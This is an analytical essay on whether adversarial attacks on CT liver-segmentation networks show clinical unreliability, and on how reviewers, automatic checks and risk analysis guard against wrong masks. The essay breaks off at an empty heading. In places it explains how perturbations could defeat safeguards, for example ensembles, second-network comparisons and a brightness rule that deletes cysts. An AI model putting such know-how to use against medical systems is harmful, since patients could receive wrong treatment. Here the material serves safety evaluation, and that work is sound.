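An attack by Chen and colleagues cut a network's liver Dice score from 0.947 to 0.058, and it is tempting to conclude that hospitals shouldn't trust such networks with patients. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Small changes to a CT scan exist that ruin the network's liver mask.
2. What holds for laboratory networks also holds for clinical products.
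3. Such changes reach the product, either because someone makes them or because scans vary in ordinary ways.
4. Nobody notices the wrong mask.

It is well established that some changes to a CT image can make laboratory segmentation networks fail, although most of the evidence averages results over several organs. This evidence doesn't show how often a scanner produces such changes. Whether anyone notices the resulting error depends more on a clinic's checks than on the network.

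Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Let E be the set of all scans on which the network fails, for example by producing a liver mask with a Dice score below 0.8. Then

ordinary failure rate = probability that a patient's scan lies in E

vulnerability to attack = probability that a patient's scan lies within a distance ε of E

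An attack tests how small a change to a scan can make the network fail, while a hospital mainly needs to know how often the network fails on the hospital's own scans. A network could be highly vulnerable to attack and still fail very rarely in ordinary use.

### From laboratory networks to clinical products

Many tools used outside the laboratory have the same designs as the networks researchers attack. *In search of truth*, a comparison of systems that outline anatomy, notes that most of these systems use nnU-Net or MONAI software. Some of these tools are already used in clinics. *Prospective deployment of an automated implementation solution for artificial intelligence translation* describes a system for radiotherapy departments that includes TotalSegmentator, whose weights anyone can download.

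Accuracy tests of commercial products provide little information about robustness. *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* tested a product on 40 patients with prostate or head and neck cancer. All the scans came from one scanner model, and the study excluded patients with two hip implants, whose metal can cause streaks across the image. These choices are reasonable for a study of accuracy, but a robustness test would need to include difficult scans.

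Keeping a network's weights secret makes harmful perturbations harder to find but does not remove them. In transfer tests by Malik and colleagues, PGD perturbations hardly affected other networks, but VAFA perturbations badly damaged their segmentation masks, so secrecy is only partial protection against an attacker. Secrecy does not protect against ordinary variation, because noise and new scanner settings affect a network whether or not anyone knows its weights.

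Products that average several networks may be harder to fool. Suppose five networks each give a pixel a liver probability of 0.95, and the mask includes pixels whose average is above 0.5. If a perturbation lowers the probability to 0.05 in two networks, the average is 0.59 and the pixel stays in the mask. If it does so in three, the average falls to 0.41 and the pixel is lost. However, networks with similar designs and training scans may all fail on the same unfamiliar scan. Post-processing that keeps only the largest connected piece removes stray islands but can't restore missing liver.

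The second premise is therefore likely to hold for clinical systems built on open tools, and it is plausible for commercial products. Only testing a particular product can establish how badly it would fail.

### The worst case and the usual case

The risk of deliberate attack gives most hospitals little reason to distrust their software's everyday output. No real attack on a clinical segmentation system appears to be on record, and an intruder has easier ways to do harm. The argument that adversarial failures show clinical unreliability therefore depends mostly on whether ordinary variation between scans can cause similar failures.

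The main objection to inferring ordinary unreliability from these attacks is that random noise of similar size has little effect. In the tests by Hanif and colleagues, noise hardly changed a UNETR network's mean Dice score, while a PGD attack of comparable size lowered it by about a third. An attacker uses the network's gradients to choose a harmful pattern from an enormous number of possible ones, whereas scanner noise isn't selected to cause errors. On this view, performance under attack is very weak evidence of performance in ordinary use.

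Ford and colleagues reply that rare errors under noise and nearby adversarial errors can have the same cause. They consider a flat boundary between the images that a network gets right and those it gets wrong. If random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel causes an error with probability μ, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

d = -σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in randomised smoothing. For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is -3.1, so the boundary is 3.1σ away.

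Noise over n pixels has a typical length of σ√n, which is 140σ for the 19,600 pixels that each position at the bottom of the original U-Net draws on. This is much longer than the 3.1σ distance to the boundary, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and so doesn't move the image towards it. The component pointing straight at the boundary has a typical size of only σ, so noise rarely pushes the image across. An attacker can move the image straight at the boundary, and so needs a change only one forty-fifth as long as the noise.

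With 10 HU of noise per pixel, the boundary would be 31 HU away and the noise would have a length of 1,400 HU. An attacker could reach the boundary by changing each of the 19,600 pixels by about 0.22 HU. The change per pixel would need to be larger if some pixels had little influence on the result, but it could still be tiny. A network that makes one error in 1,000 noisy scans could therefore have an adversarial error very close to every scan.

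#### Evidence for the geometric account

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers of small (CIFAR-10) and larger (ImageNet) photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction.

They also use a theorem that holds for a failure region of any shape. If a network fails on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within -σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps failures as far away as the theorem allows.

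The theorem may suit CT better than photographs because a patient's scan already contains noise, so we can treat it as one random draw around a noise-free image of the same anatomy. We can also define failure over the whole mask, for example as a Dice score below 0.8, instead of by a single pixel's label. Noise in neighbouring CT voxels is correlated, so the distance would have to account for this.

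Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a reason to distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary ones. They studied an artificial image-classification task with a known true boundary between the classes. When training approximated unlimited data, ordinary errors were mostly on difficult images near that boundary, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only perturbed images that the task could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

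If liver networks behave the same way, most perturbed scans that fool them are scans no scanner would produce. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on CT, where the set of possible scans is much harder to define.

#### What an attack of the usual size can show

The geometry shows that noise and attacks are related, but it doesn't show that noise often causes errors. If the decision boundary were flat and 5σ away, noise would cause an error in about one in 3.5 million scans. With 10 HU of noise, an attacker could reach that boundary by changing each pixel by 0.36 HU. If an attack needs much more than this, noise alone will almost never make the network fail.

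CT attacks usually allow changes of about 6 to 13 HU per pixel. Changing each of 19,600 pixels by 12.5 HU produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1,750 HU, or 175 times the noise standard deviation of 10 HU. An attack this large can succeed whether noise ruins the mask for one scan in 1,000 or for none. To use attacks to judge the risk from noise, researchers would have to find the smallest change that ruins each mask and check whether it is a fraction of 1 HU per pixel.

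Ordinary tests can also miss rare failures. If a network failed on one scan in 1,000, its mean Dice score on a few dozen scans would probably look normal. A hospital would need to test about 3,000 scans without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that level. The published tests, in which noise had little effect, therefore rule out frequent failures but not rare ones.

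### How liver masks respond to a lower dose

Researchers can measure the effect of ordinary variation directly. Reducing the X-ray dose is the nearest ordinary equivalent of adding noise, and it has the best liver-specific evidence. In *Deep learning-based segmentation of ultra-low-dose CT images*, Salimi, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) used raw data from 274 CT scans in Geneva to simulate lower doses. They then used an nnU-Net trained on ordinary scans to outline the organs at each dose.

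The table compares each liver mask with the same network's mask at full dose. The noise values are rough estimates based on the assumptions that noise is 10 HU at full dose and that its variance is inversely proportional to dose.

| Dose | Added noise (HU) | Mean liver Dice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.978 | 0.073 |
| 25% | 17 | 0.973 | 0.076 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.962 | 0.101 |
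| 5% | 44 | 0.946 | 0.110 |
| 2% | 70 | 0.880 | 0.167 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.775 | 0.246 |

At a quarter of the dose, the added noise would be larger than many adversarial perturbations, but the liver masks hardly changed. This supports the objection that worst-case performance differs greatly from usual performance. However, the scores measure agreement with the full-dose masks rather than accuracy, so a low-dose mask that repeated a full-dose mask's errors would still score well.

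The standard deviations suggest that a few scans scored far below the average. At half dose, the figures would fit about 271 scans scoring 0.985 and two or three scoring around 0.2. The low scores may come from scans that show very little of the liver, where a small error lowers Dice a lot, but they could also be serious failures.

The effect of dose also depends on the network. Salimi and colleagues found that MOOSE, another free segmentation tool, deteriorated faster, and its Dice scores were below 0.5 for most organs at less than 15% of the dose. They also describe a test by Tsanda and colleagues in which reducing the tube current to 20% lowered TotalSegmentator's Dice score by only 3%.

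Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, tested TotalSegmentator on 50 chest scans with simulated doses as low as 1% of the full dose. Even at low doses, the liver masks stayed close to the full-dose masks. They then used the average HU value inside each mask to identify fatty livers, which look darker on CT. At 3% of the full dose, 88% of the results agreed with those at full dose. Correcting for an overall shift in HU values raised agreement to 96%, so most of the errors came from the HU values and not from the masks.

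Real low-dose scans can be harder to segment than simulated ones. Salimi and colleagues inspected 30 real scans from three local collections. In 25 of them, the ordinary nnU-Net got at least one organ wrong that a network retrained on low-dose scans outlined better. The problems were worse in larger patients, in patients with their arms at their sides, and with fixed-tube-current protocols. The liver was not among the organs most often affected.

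In some of their examples, TotalSegmentator and MOOSE found only a few organs, whereas Li, Chang and colleagues obtained stable liver masks with TotalSegmentator. The results may differ because real low-dose scans can contain streaks and because, as Li, Chang and colleagues acknowledge, their simulation probably underestimates electronic noise at the lowest doses. The examples were also a small selection, so they can't show how often TotalSegmentator fails.

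### Reconstruction, scanner, contrast and disease

The evidence on other kinds of variation is weaker. A scanner's software can produce smoother or sharper images from the same raw data, and the choice of reconstruction method changes their texture. Salimi and colleagues' retrained network had an average liver Dice of 0.966 at doses of 1% to 5%, and its results were consistent across two reconstruction methods and slice thicknesses of 1 and 2 mm. But its training had included both methods and both thicknesses, so the result doesn't show how a network performs with a method it wasn't trained on.

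Even this network had bad cases, with a lowest liver Dice of 0.123 and a largest difference in liver volume of 905 ml. The full-dose reference masks came from another network, so some of these apparent errors may be errors in the reference.

A test of reconstruction settings should use the same patients throughout, to separate the effect of the settings from differences in anatomy. Huang, Rhee and colleagues (2021) did this for head and neck contouring in *Impact of slice thickness, pixel size, and CT dose*, creating 183 versions of scans from 11 patients. The same design would work for the liver.

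*TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for segmenting liver lesions, compares results across centres whose scans differed in scanner type, noise and average pixel width (0.69 to 0.86 mm). Dice scores did not differ significantly between centres (p > 0.20), but the comparison used average scores from only six or seven teams, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Lesion scores may also behave differently from whole-liver scores. For whole livers, *DeepTumorVQA* reported scores of about 0.95 for a U-Net on two outside datasets, so a change of hospital does not necessarily lower scores nearly as much as an attack can.

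Contrast phase, the time between the injection of a contrast agent and the scan, can change the brightness difference between the liver and its neighbours by tens of HU. Salimi and colleagues write that recent networks tolerate scans with or without contrast, but their dose experiment does not test this. *TriALS* attributes its stable results to its use of venous-phase scans, in which the liver is bright, so the results may not apply to scans without contrast.

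Disease and surgery can be harder still because they change the anatomy. *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario* (2024) presents a benchmark of 413 patients with abdominal lesions, divided into those who had no surgery, those who had only the lesion and nearby tissue removed, and those who had a whole organ removed. Separate scores for these groups are more useful than one average, which could hide poor results in the patients with the most unusual anatomy.

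#### The SAM test on spleen CT

In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (April 2026) tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans of the spleen. Basu applied ten simulated changes, including noise, blur, lower resolution and altered contrast. The mean Dice score was 0.9145 on unaltered slices, and none of the changes moved it by more than 0.008. Noise and blur slightly improved it.

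The task was easier than it would be in a clinic because Basu gave SAM a box drawn around the expert's mask on every slice. The box marked the spleen's location however much the image had changed. Basu acknowledges that this gives a best-case estimate of stability.

The test also has no scans of the same patient from different scanners, and it changes only one property at a time. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 25. Basu doesn't state the unit, but this would be about 39 HU if the unit is a step on the 255-step grey scale. The liver appears only in a separate comparison without simulated changes, where SAM scored 0.853.

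Even so, the result is a useful contrast with *Attack-SAM*, which reports attacks that can erase SAM's masks on photographs. The images and tasks differ, but together the studies suggest that a network can be stable under ordinary changes and still fail under attack.

#### A different meaning of "robust"

Some papers call a network "robust" without attacking it. In Brunese and colleagues' 2025 study of a liver U-Net, the word means that the network works on a second dataset. They trained one network on each of two public CT collections and tested both on 20 images from each collection.

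| Training images | Test images | Liver Dice |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | First collection | 0.788 |
| First collection | Second collection | 0.857 |
| Second collection | Second collection | 0.888 |
| Second collection | First collection | 0.850 |

The first network did better on the unfamiliar collection than on its own, perhaps because the second collection's test images were easier. With only 20 images in each test set, chance could also explain much of the difference. For the last result, Brunese and colleagues report 0.85 for both Dice and intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area), but Dice is higher for any partly correct mask. On a single image, an intersection over union of 0.85 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.92, so at least one of the reported figures is probably wrong.

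Testing on a second dataset is worthwhile, but it doesn't identify which differences a network can tolerate, and it provides no information about attacks.

### Does resistance to attack predict resistance to ordinary variation?

Attack tests would be useful to hospitals even without attackers if networks that resist attacks also coped better with ordinary variation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest comparison of segmentation networks, tested 76 models on photographs, using three attacks and 15 kinds of image damage such as noise, blur and fog. It found only a modest connection between resistance to attacks and resistance to image damage.

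With a Euclidean limit on the attack, models that did better under attack tended to do better on damaged images, but the correlation wasn't strong. With a per-pixel limit of 8/255, almost every model failed completely, so the scores couldn't show which models were more robust. CT researchers often use this limit, and their results may have the same problem when every network's score falls close to zero.

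*SemSegBench & DetecBench* defines "reliability" as a model's lowest score under attack, so failure under attack is unreliability by definition. The definition is fine for comparing models, but a hospital can't treat the score as a failure rate on its patients.

Training experiments suggest that the link between resisting attacks and coping with ordinary variation depends on the kind of variation. Ford and colleagues found that training photograph classifiers against attacks made them better at handling noise and blur but worse with fog and altered contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55% after adversarial training, compared with about 85% after ordinary training. If liver networks behave similarly, training against attacks could make them more accurate on low-dose scans but less accurate when the contrast phase changes.

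Even resistance to noise does not always improve with resistance to attacks. Ford and colleagues describe a digit classifier that adversarial training made more resistant to small perturbations but not to random noise. A liver network therefore needs separate tests for attacks, low-dose scans and changes in contrast.

They also describe a photograph classifier that was 57% accurate on very noisy images but only 10% accurate on the same images saved as compressed files. The change from compression was hard for people to see, and nobody had designed it to fool the network. This shows that the third premise can be true without an attacker, at least for classifiers and badly degraded images. The dose results suggest that such failures are uncommon for whole livers at moderate doses.

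### Attacks as a stress test

Mercolli and colleagues, who ran the Bern liver experiment, argue that even a hospital that expects no attacker can use adversarial examples to test a network under extreme conditions, and that a good score on test images doesn't measure robustness. This is a weaker conclusion than saying the networks are unreliable. The researchers compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, which reveal something about human vision without showing that people usually see badly.

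They expect random variation in ordinary scans not to strain the network too much, and they don't assume that these scans resemble attacks. Their example of a hospital risk analysis therefore gives a faulty output from a non-robust network an occurrence score of only 3 out of 10. The scores are illustrative, but the reasoning fits the evidence that liver masks change little when the radiation dose is moderately reduced.

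Their claim about test scores needs only the first premise, that small changes can ruin a mask. A single network with a high Dice score on ordinary scans and a very low one under attack is enough to show that a high score on ordinary scans doesn't guarantee a high score under attack. The Bern network is a poor example because it was already weak before the attack. Chen and colleagues' network is a better one because it was accurate. Ma and Liang's two hippocampus networks are an even better example, because they had similar scores on unaltered images, but under the same attack one network's score fell almost to zero while the other kept most of its score.

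To use attacks as a stress test of a clinical product, the hospital or vendor must also attack the product itself or have good reason to think that laboratory results carry over to it. A stress test doesn't require the third or fourth premise, because it can reveal a weakness even if ordinary scans never trigger it and staff would notice if one did.

A hospital that wants to use a network's failure under attack to predict everyday errors needs evidence that the two are linked for its kind of scan. For errors caused by changes in dose, contrast or scanner, it is usually simpler to test the network directly on scans that vary in those ways.

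## Keeping a wrong liver mask from harming a patient

A wrong liver mask harms a patient only if staff act on it. In radiotherapy, several people see the mask, or the plan built on it, before treatment starts. Experiments with deliberately wrong contours suggest that these people remove most errors, but not reliably enough for their review to be the only safeguard.

### From the planning scan to the treatment

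| Step | What a wrong liver mask changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning scan | Nothing yet, though the scan may already contain the cause of the error | The radiographer, if the change is visible |
| Automatic contour | The outline that staff start from | Nobody yet, unless software checks the mask |
| Review | The edits that staff make and the outline they approve | The planner and the oncologist |
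| Dose optimisation | Where the beams go and what liver dose the software reports | The planner, if the dose looks odd for the tumour's position |
| Plan check | Whether the plan appears to meet the liver's dose limit | A physicist, or colleagues at a peer-review meeting |
| Treatment | The dose that the liver receives | Radiographers who compare the day's images with the outlines |

A mask that is too small leaves some liver unprotected during optimisation, while one that is too large may lead the software to lower the dose to the tumour to spare tissue that needs no protection. Lin and colleagues point out that if a network mistakes a large cyst for a tumour, the plan will aim a high dose at the cyst and give less to the real tumour.

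In the plan check, a physicist who judges the plan by its dose figures can easily miss a wrong liver mask, because the software calculated those figures from the same mask. In the earlier dose example, the software reported 10 Gy when the liver was receiving 15 Gy, so the plan appeared to meet its limit. The physicist would have to look at the outline on the scan to find the problem. A second doctor may be more likely to notice it. *The quantitative impact of joint peer review with a specialist radiologist* concludes that having a radiologist at review meetings can help avoid gross contouring errors, although it studied tumour outlines in the head and neck.

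A missed error can also affect later patients. At Kim and colleagues' clinic in Seoul, staff store their corrected contours so that engineers can use them for further training. Any error the staff miss could end up in the training data.

Fewer people may see the mask behind a liver-volume report. Software outlines the liver, someone checks the outline, and a surgeon or another physician receives a volume in millilitres. If the report doesn't include pictures of the outline, that physician can't see what the software measured.

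In radioembolisation, a volume error carries straight through to the dose. For yttrium-90, a common choice of radioactive material, a standard formula gives the activity to inject:

activity (GBq) = intended dose (Gy) × mass of treated liver (kg) / 50

Suppose the physician wants to give 120 Gy to 0.5 kg of liver, and none of the beads escape to the lungs. The correct activity is 1.2 GBq. If the mask wrongly includes 0.1 kg of neighbouring tissue, the formula gives 1.44 GBq, and the liver receives 144 Gy.

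### How well reviewers correct automatic contours

*OSAIRIS*, an evaluation of the open-source contouring system of the same name, provides the most direct evidence. Researchers hid errors in automatic contours and gave them to clinicians to edit. The clinicians removed 72% of the errors in head and neck contours and 81% of those in prostate contours. The researchers also found anchoring bias, the tendency to keep corrections too close to the first outline seen, which seemed stronger for some structures than for others. The system doesn't outline the liver, so the rates for liver masks could be higher or lower.

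Clinicians can also notice an error and correct too little of it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, studied this with 13 physicians in Essen. The researchers used software to transfer outlines of a bladder cancer target from one scan to a later one, then picked 13 patches of the outline where two software methods differed by more than 5 mm. The physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which method had produced them.

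In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Physicians left 70% of the original error on average, ranging from 43% for the most thorough to essentially all of it for the least thorough. Those with at least two years of contouring experience left somewhat less than beginners did.

The outline of a bladder target is harder to correct than that of a liver. The target includes tissue that may contain microscopic cancer, so part of its edge follows no visible boundary, and the physicians worked on the lower-quality scans that treatment machines produce. The liver's edge is easy to see against fat or lung, but the contrast is lower where the liver touches the stomach or the muscle of the abdominal wall, and reviewers may rely more on the outline they are given there.

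People reading medical images also follow wrong advice from software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

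A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. That rate counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled them. The order of the steps probably also kept the rate low, because the experts had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, while a planner who edits a finished liver outline has not. Drawing the whole liver by hand first would use up the time that the software saves, but a planner could draw a few slices near the tumour before opening the automatic outline.

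#### What happens in routine use

Clinicians seem to edit less as they get used to a system, but it is hard to tell whether they have become careless. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,255 patients over 18 months, during which the share of organs that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Mason and colleagues link this to new versions of the vendor's networks, changes in local contouring practice, and fewer edits that made no clinical difference, but automation bias would produce the same trend.

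*Detecting automation bias*, a poster about a department where four radiographers edit the contours, compares the amount of editing in routine use with the amount in the department's initial tests. In July 2024, the researchers showed the radiographers interim results to try to reduce automation bias. Having someone check the approved contours again is a stronger method. *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning* describes such a check of 30 pelvic cases, in which an experienced planner graded the clinical significance of each remaining error.

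Agreement between clinicians cannot safely replace such checks. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* found that physicians' outlines agreed more closely when they all started from an AI contour. That could mean that the AI made the physicians more accurate, or that they all kept the AI's mistakes.

### Large errors and subtle ones

Within the range it tested, the Essen experiment did not find that reviewers catch large errors more easily than small ones. The worse outline stayed worse in 91% of comparisons where the two methods differed by more than about 7 mm, and in 88% where they differed by less. All of these errors were local, on patches smaller than 25 square centimetres, so the result is weak evidence about how reviewers handle a mask that has lost half the liver or broken into fragments. Almost any reviewer would redraw such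 a mask.

Such gross failures are rare in ordinary use. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, describe them as extremely rare for the head and neck organs they tested. Reviewers may stop looking for failures because they see so few.

Errors are harder to catch when the wrong mask looks like a normal liver. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) warns that automatic contours often have smooth edges and a suitable shape, which can make mistakes difficult to see. It tells reviewers to check every slice from three directions, using the right display window, and to start with the organs closest to the target. Errors matter most where the dose changes steeply, so a 5 mm error beside the tumour deserves more attention than the same error at the far end of the liver.

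Kim and colleagues' staff spent about two minutes refining each liver, on scans with slices 2.5 mm apart. A liver 16 cm tall would cover 64 of these slices, which leaves just under two seconds for each if the two minutes included checking. In that time a reviewer would notice a missing lobe but might miss a boundary that has moved 5 mm into the liver over a dozen slices.

Anyone who looks at the shattered masks that most published attacks produce will therefore notice that they are wrong, but a smooth error of 5 to 10 mm in a low-contrast area could plausibly go unnoticed. Such an error can occur without an attack, although a capable attacker would have good reason to aim for one.

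### Automatic checks

Software can check a mask before a person sees it. The simplest check is a volume limit, which would flag an empty mask or a liver of 4 litres. Tighter limits are difficult because healthy livers vary so much in size. For a person with a body surface area of 1.8 square metres, a formula by Vauthey and colleagues predicts a liver volume of about 1,490 ml, and one by Urata and colleagues predicts about 1,270 ml. A mask that leaves out 200 ml of a 1,500 ml liver would give a volume of 1,300 ml, which is between the two predictions and would pass any limit wide enough to allow for both.

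Comparing the mask with the same patient's earlier scan is a stricter check, but surgery and disease change the liver. Most patients in Kim and colleagues' study had already received treatment, and some had lost liver volume after an operation.

Shape checks test for holes, missing slices and disconnected pieces, all of which the Royal College of Radiologists lists among the common faults of automatic contours. They should catch a fragmented mask but would miss a smooth false edge, and they can flag a correct outline of unusual anatomy. One of Kim and colleagues' test patients had an enlarged left lobe that reached the region of the spleen. The network did worse on that patient than on the others, so a check would be useful there, but it might have flagged even a perfect outline.

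An attacker might exploit a check based on brightness to harm a patient. Lin and colleagues' software deletes any suspected tumour whose typical brightness is below 45 HU, on the assumption that it is a cyst. If a tumour averages 55 HU, a perturbation that darkens it by 13 HU, to 42 HU, would make the software delete it even if the network had outlined it perfectly.

#### A second network

Another check is to run a different network on the same scan and compare the two masks. PGD perturbations hardly transferred between networks in the tests by Malik and colleagues, so the second mask would usually stay close to normal and the comparison would reveal the error. VAFA perturbations degraded the masks from both networks, but an attack can pass this check only if it makes both networks wrong in the same place.

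If two networks omit the same 300 ml of a 1,500 ml liver, their masks are identical and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If they each omit a separate 300 ml, each mask contains 1,200 ml and they share only 900 ml, so the Dice score between them is 2 × 900 / 2,400, or 0.75. Two good liver masks normally have a much higher Dice score.

An attacker with full access to both networks could compute one perturbation that pushes both towards the same false outline. This is harder than fooling one network but uses the same mathematics. Even without an attack, two similar networks may make the same mistake on unusual anatomy.

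#### Uncertainty maps

An uncertainty map highlights the voxels where the network is unsure, and *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) suggests that drawing a reviewer's attention to them could partly counteract automation bias. One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probability p:

H = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p)

A voxel's entropy H is 1 bit when its liver probability p is 0.5, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99 or 0.01. If an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.01 in a liver voxel, the entropy map therefore looks the same there as before. The map would reveal the attack only where it barely succeeded and left p near 0.5. A map can be worse than none if a reviewer takes a blank area as proof that the outline there is right.

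#### Dose checks and false alarms

Software can also judge contours by their effect on the dose. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* does this for organs at risk in the brain, to help staff decide which contours need attention. The principle suits the liver because an error far from the beams may not matter. But a dose check can't detect missing liver if the wrong mask is its only information about the liver, so it needs a second outline for comparison.

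Every check also produces false alarms. Suppose 1 mask in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong masks and 5% of the good ones. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 9 wrong masks and about 500 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms.

Temple and Rowbottom suggest that as contours improve, clinics may be able to stop inspecting every one by hand, if automatic checks are accurate enough. Relying on these checks may work for ordinary errors, which don't adapt to them, but it would be a poor defence against an attacker, who can study a fixed set of software rules and design a mask that satisfies them all.

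### The Task Group 100 method

A hospital has to decide which of these safeguards are worth the effort. In 2016, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) published a method for doing so in the report of its Task Group 100. Mercolli and colleagues recommend this method for AI because radiotherapy departments have already learned to treat patients safely with complicated machines that can fail in many ways.

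The method begins with a process map, a diagram of every step leading to the patient's treatment. In the Bern example, the hospital acquires a scan, a network analyses it, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment, so the network affects the patient only through the physicians' decisions.

Next, a team lists the ways in which each step can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Occurrence (O) is how often it happens, severity (S) is how much harm it does, and lack of detectability (D) is how likely it is to go unnoticed. The product of the three is the risk priority number. Mercolli and colleagues give these scores for three causes of a faulty network output:

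| Cause | O | S | D | O × S × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Network that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Broken hardware is rare and easy to notice. A network that isn't robust gets the highest possible score for difficulty of detection (D), partly because the first round of scoring deliberately ignores the hospital's existing checks. At this stage, the hospital can assume the worst without knowing how robust the network is.

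The third tool, a fault tree, works backwards from the harm. At the top is a patient who receives the wrong treatment, and below it are the events that could lead to that. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. An "and" gate means that all of them must happen. In the Bern tree, a faulty network output leads to a wrong prescription only if the output is wrong and the physicians fail to recognise the error. If the two events have known probabilities,

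probability of harm = probability of a wrong mask × probability that reviewers miss it

If 1 mask in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer misses 1 wrong mask in 5, a wrong mask gets past review for 1 patient in 5,000. A second check that independently misses 1 in 5 would reduce that to 1 in 25,000. A second check that looks only at dose figures calculated from the wrong mask might not reduce it at all.

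Because of the "and" gate, Mercolli and colleagues lower D in a second round of scoring. They don't give a new value, but if review lowers D from 10 to 3, the risk priority number falls to 3 × 8 × 3 = 72.

On the Task Group's scale, however, a score of 3 means that reviewers miss only about 1 error in 200. In the *OSAIRIS* experiment, 19% of the prostate errors and 28% of the head and neck errors survived editing, which corresponds to a D of 9 or 10 and a risk priority number of 216 or 240. Errors severe enough to score 8 for harm may be easier to see than the ones in that experiment. But a department should have evidence from its own reviewers before entering a 3 in its table, and it will probably need another barrier for subtle errors. Mercolli and colleagues also advise against relying on a single barrier.

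They warn that their scores are only illustrative and that no hospital should copy them. Reliable data on failures is often missing, so the scores depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them, and raising the occurrence score (O) from 3 to 4 would raise the risk priority number from 240 to 320. They also question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful, because the scales aren't proportional to real frequencies. For example, missing 1 error in 200 instead of 1 in 4 makes harm 50 times less likely but lowers the risk priority number only from 240 to 72.

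The method is more useful for finding weak steps than for measuring risk. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes Nealon and colleagues' analysis of a tool that automatically draws contours and plans treatment. They found 290 ways the process could fail. The largest group involved the steps where people edit, review and upload the contours, so review can introduce new errors as well as catch the network's.

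### Tests before and after installation

The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to test a contouring system on local scans before using it on patients, ideally with at least 20 scans for each clinical protocol. The tests should combine overlap, distance and volume scores with dose calculations and visual inspection. They should include difficult cases, such as patients with metal implants or earlier surgery, and scans without contrast. The department then records which patients and scan types the system is approved for.

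A test of 20 scans can reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If the network fails on 1 patient in 100, a test of 20 patients has an 82% chance of showing no failures. Even after 20 good results, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The College recognises this problem, and adds that whole-organ scores are unlikely to reveal a rare local error in a large organ. It therefore relies on clinicians to inspect every contour in daily use. In *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*, Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein (2026) likewise hold the professional who approves a contour responsible for its use.

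A department should test its reviewers as well as its software. It could insert a few wrong liver masks among normal ones, some crude and some subtle, and count how many the staff correct before the plans go any further. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a later step. Five physicists reviewed 20 automatic plans, five of which contained deliberate errors in the prescription or safety margin. The same experiment with liver masks would let a department measure D.

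#### Periodic tests and perturbed scans

The College recommends running the system on a fixed set of scans at least once a year after installation and whenever the imaging system changes. A new reconstruction method on the scanner can affect the contours even if the contouring software is unchanged. The same network can also give different results on new hardware or with a new software library. The vendor should give a retrained network a new version number, and the department should evaluate it before use.

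Mercolli and colleagues propose a similar routine but would add adversarial examples, random data and corrupted files to the library. The College doesn't ask for adversarial tests in its guidance. For a liver product, the library might contain ordinary scans, copies with simulated low-dose noise, and copies with perturbations computed on a public network. The department would save the masks from the first run and investigate any later run in which a mask's volume or outline changed by more than a set amount.

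Fixed perturbed scans are good for detecting changes to a network, but they can give false reassurance after an update. A perturbation exploits the weights of a particular network. If the vendor retrains the network, the old perturbation may stop working even though a new one would do just as much damage. Properly repeating the attack requires access to the new weights, so in practice only the vendor or a tester working under an agreement with it can do this.

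#### What vendors should disclose

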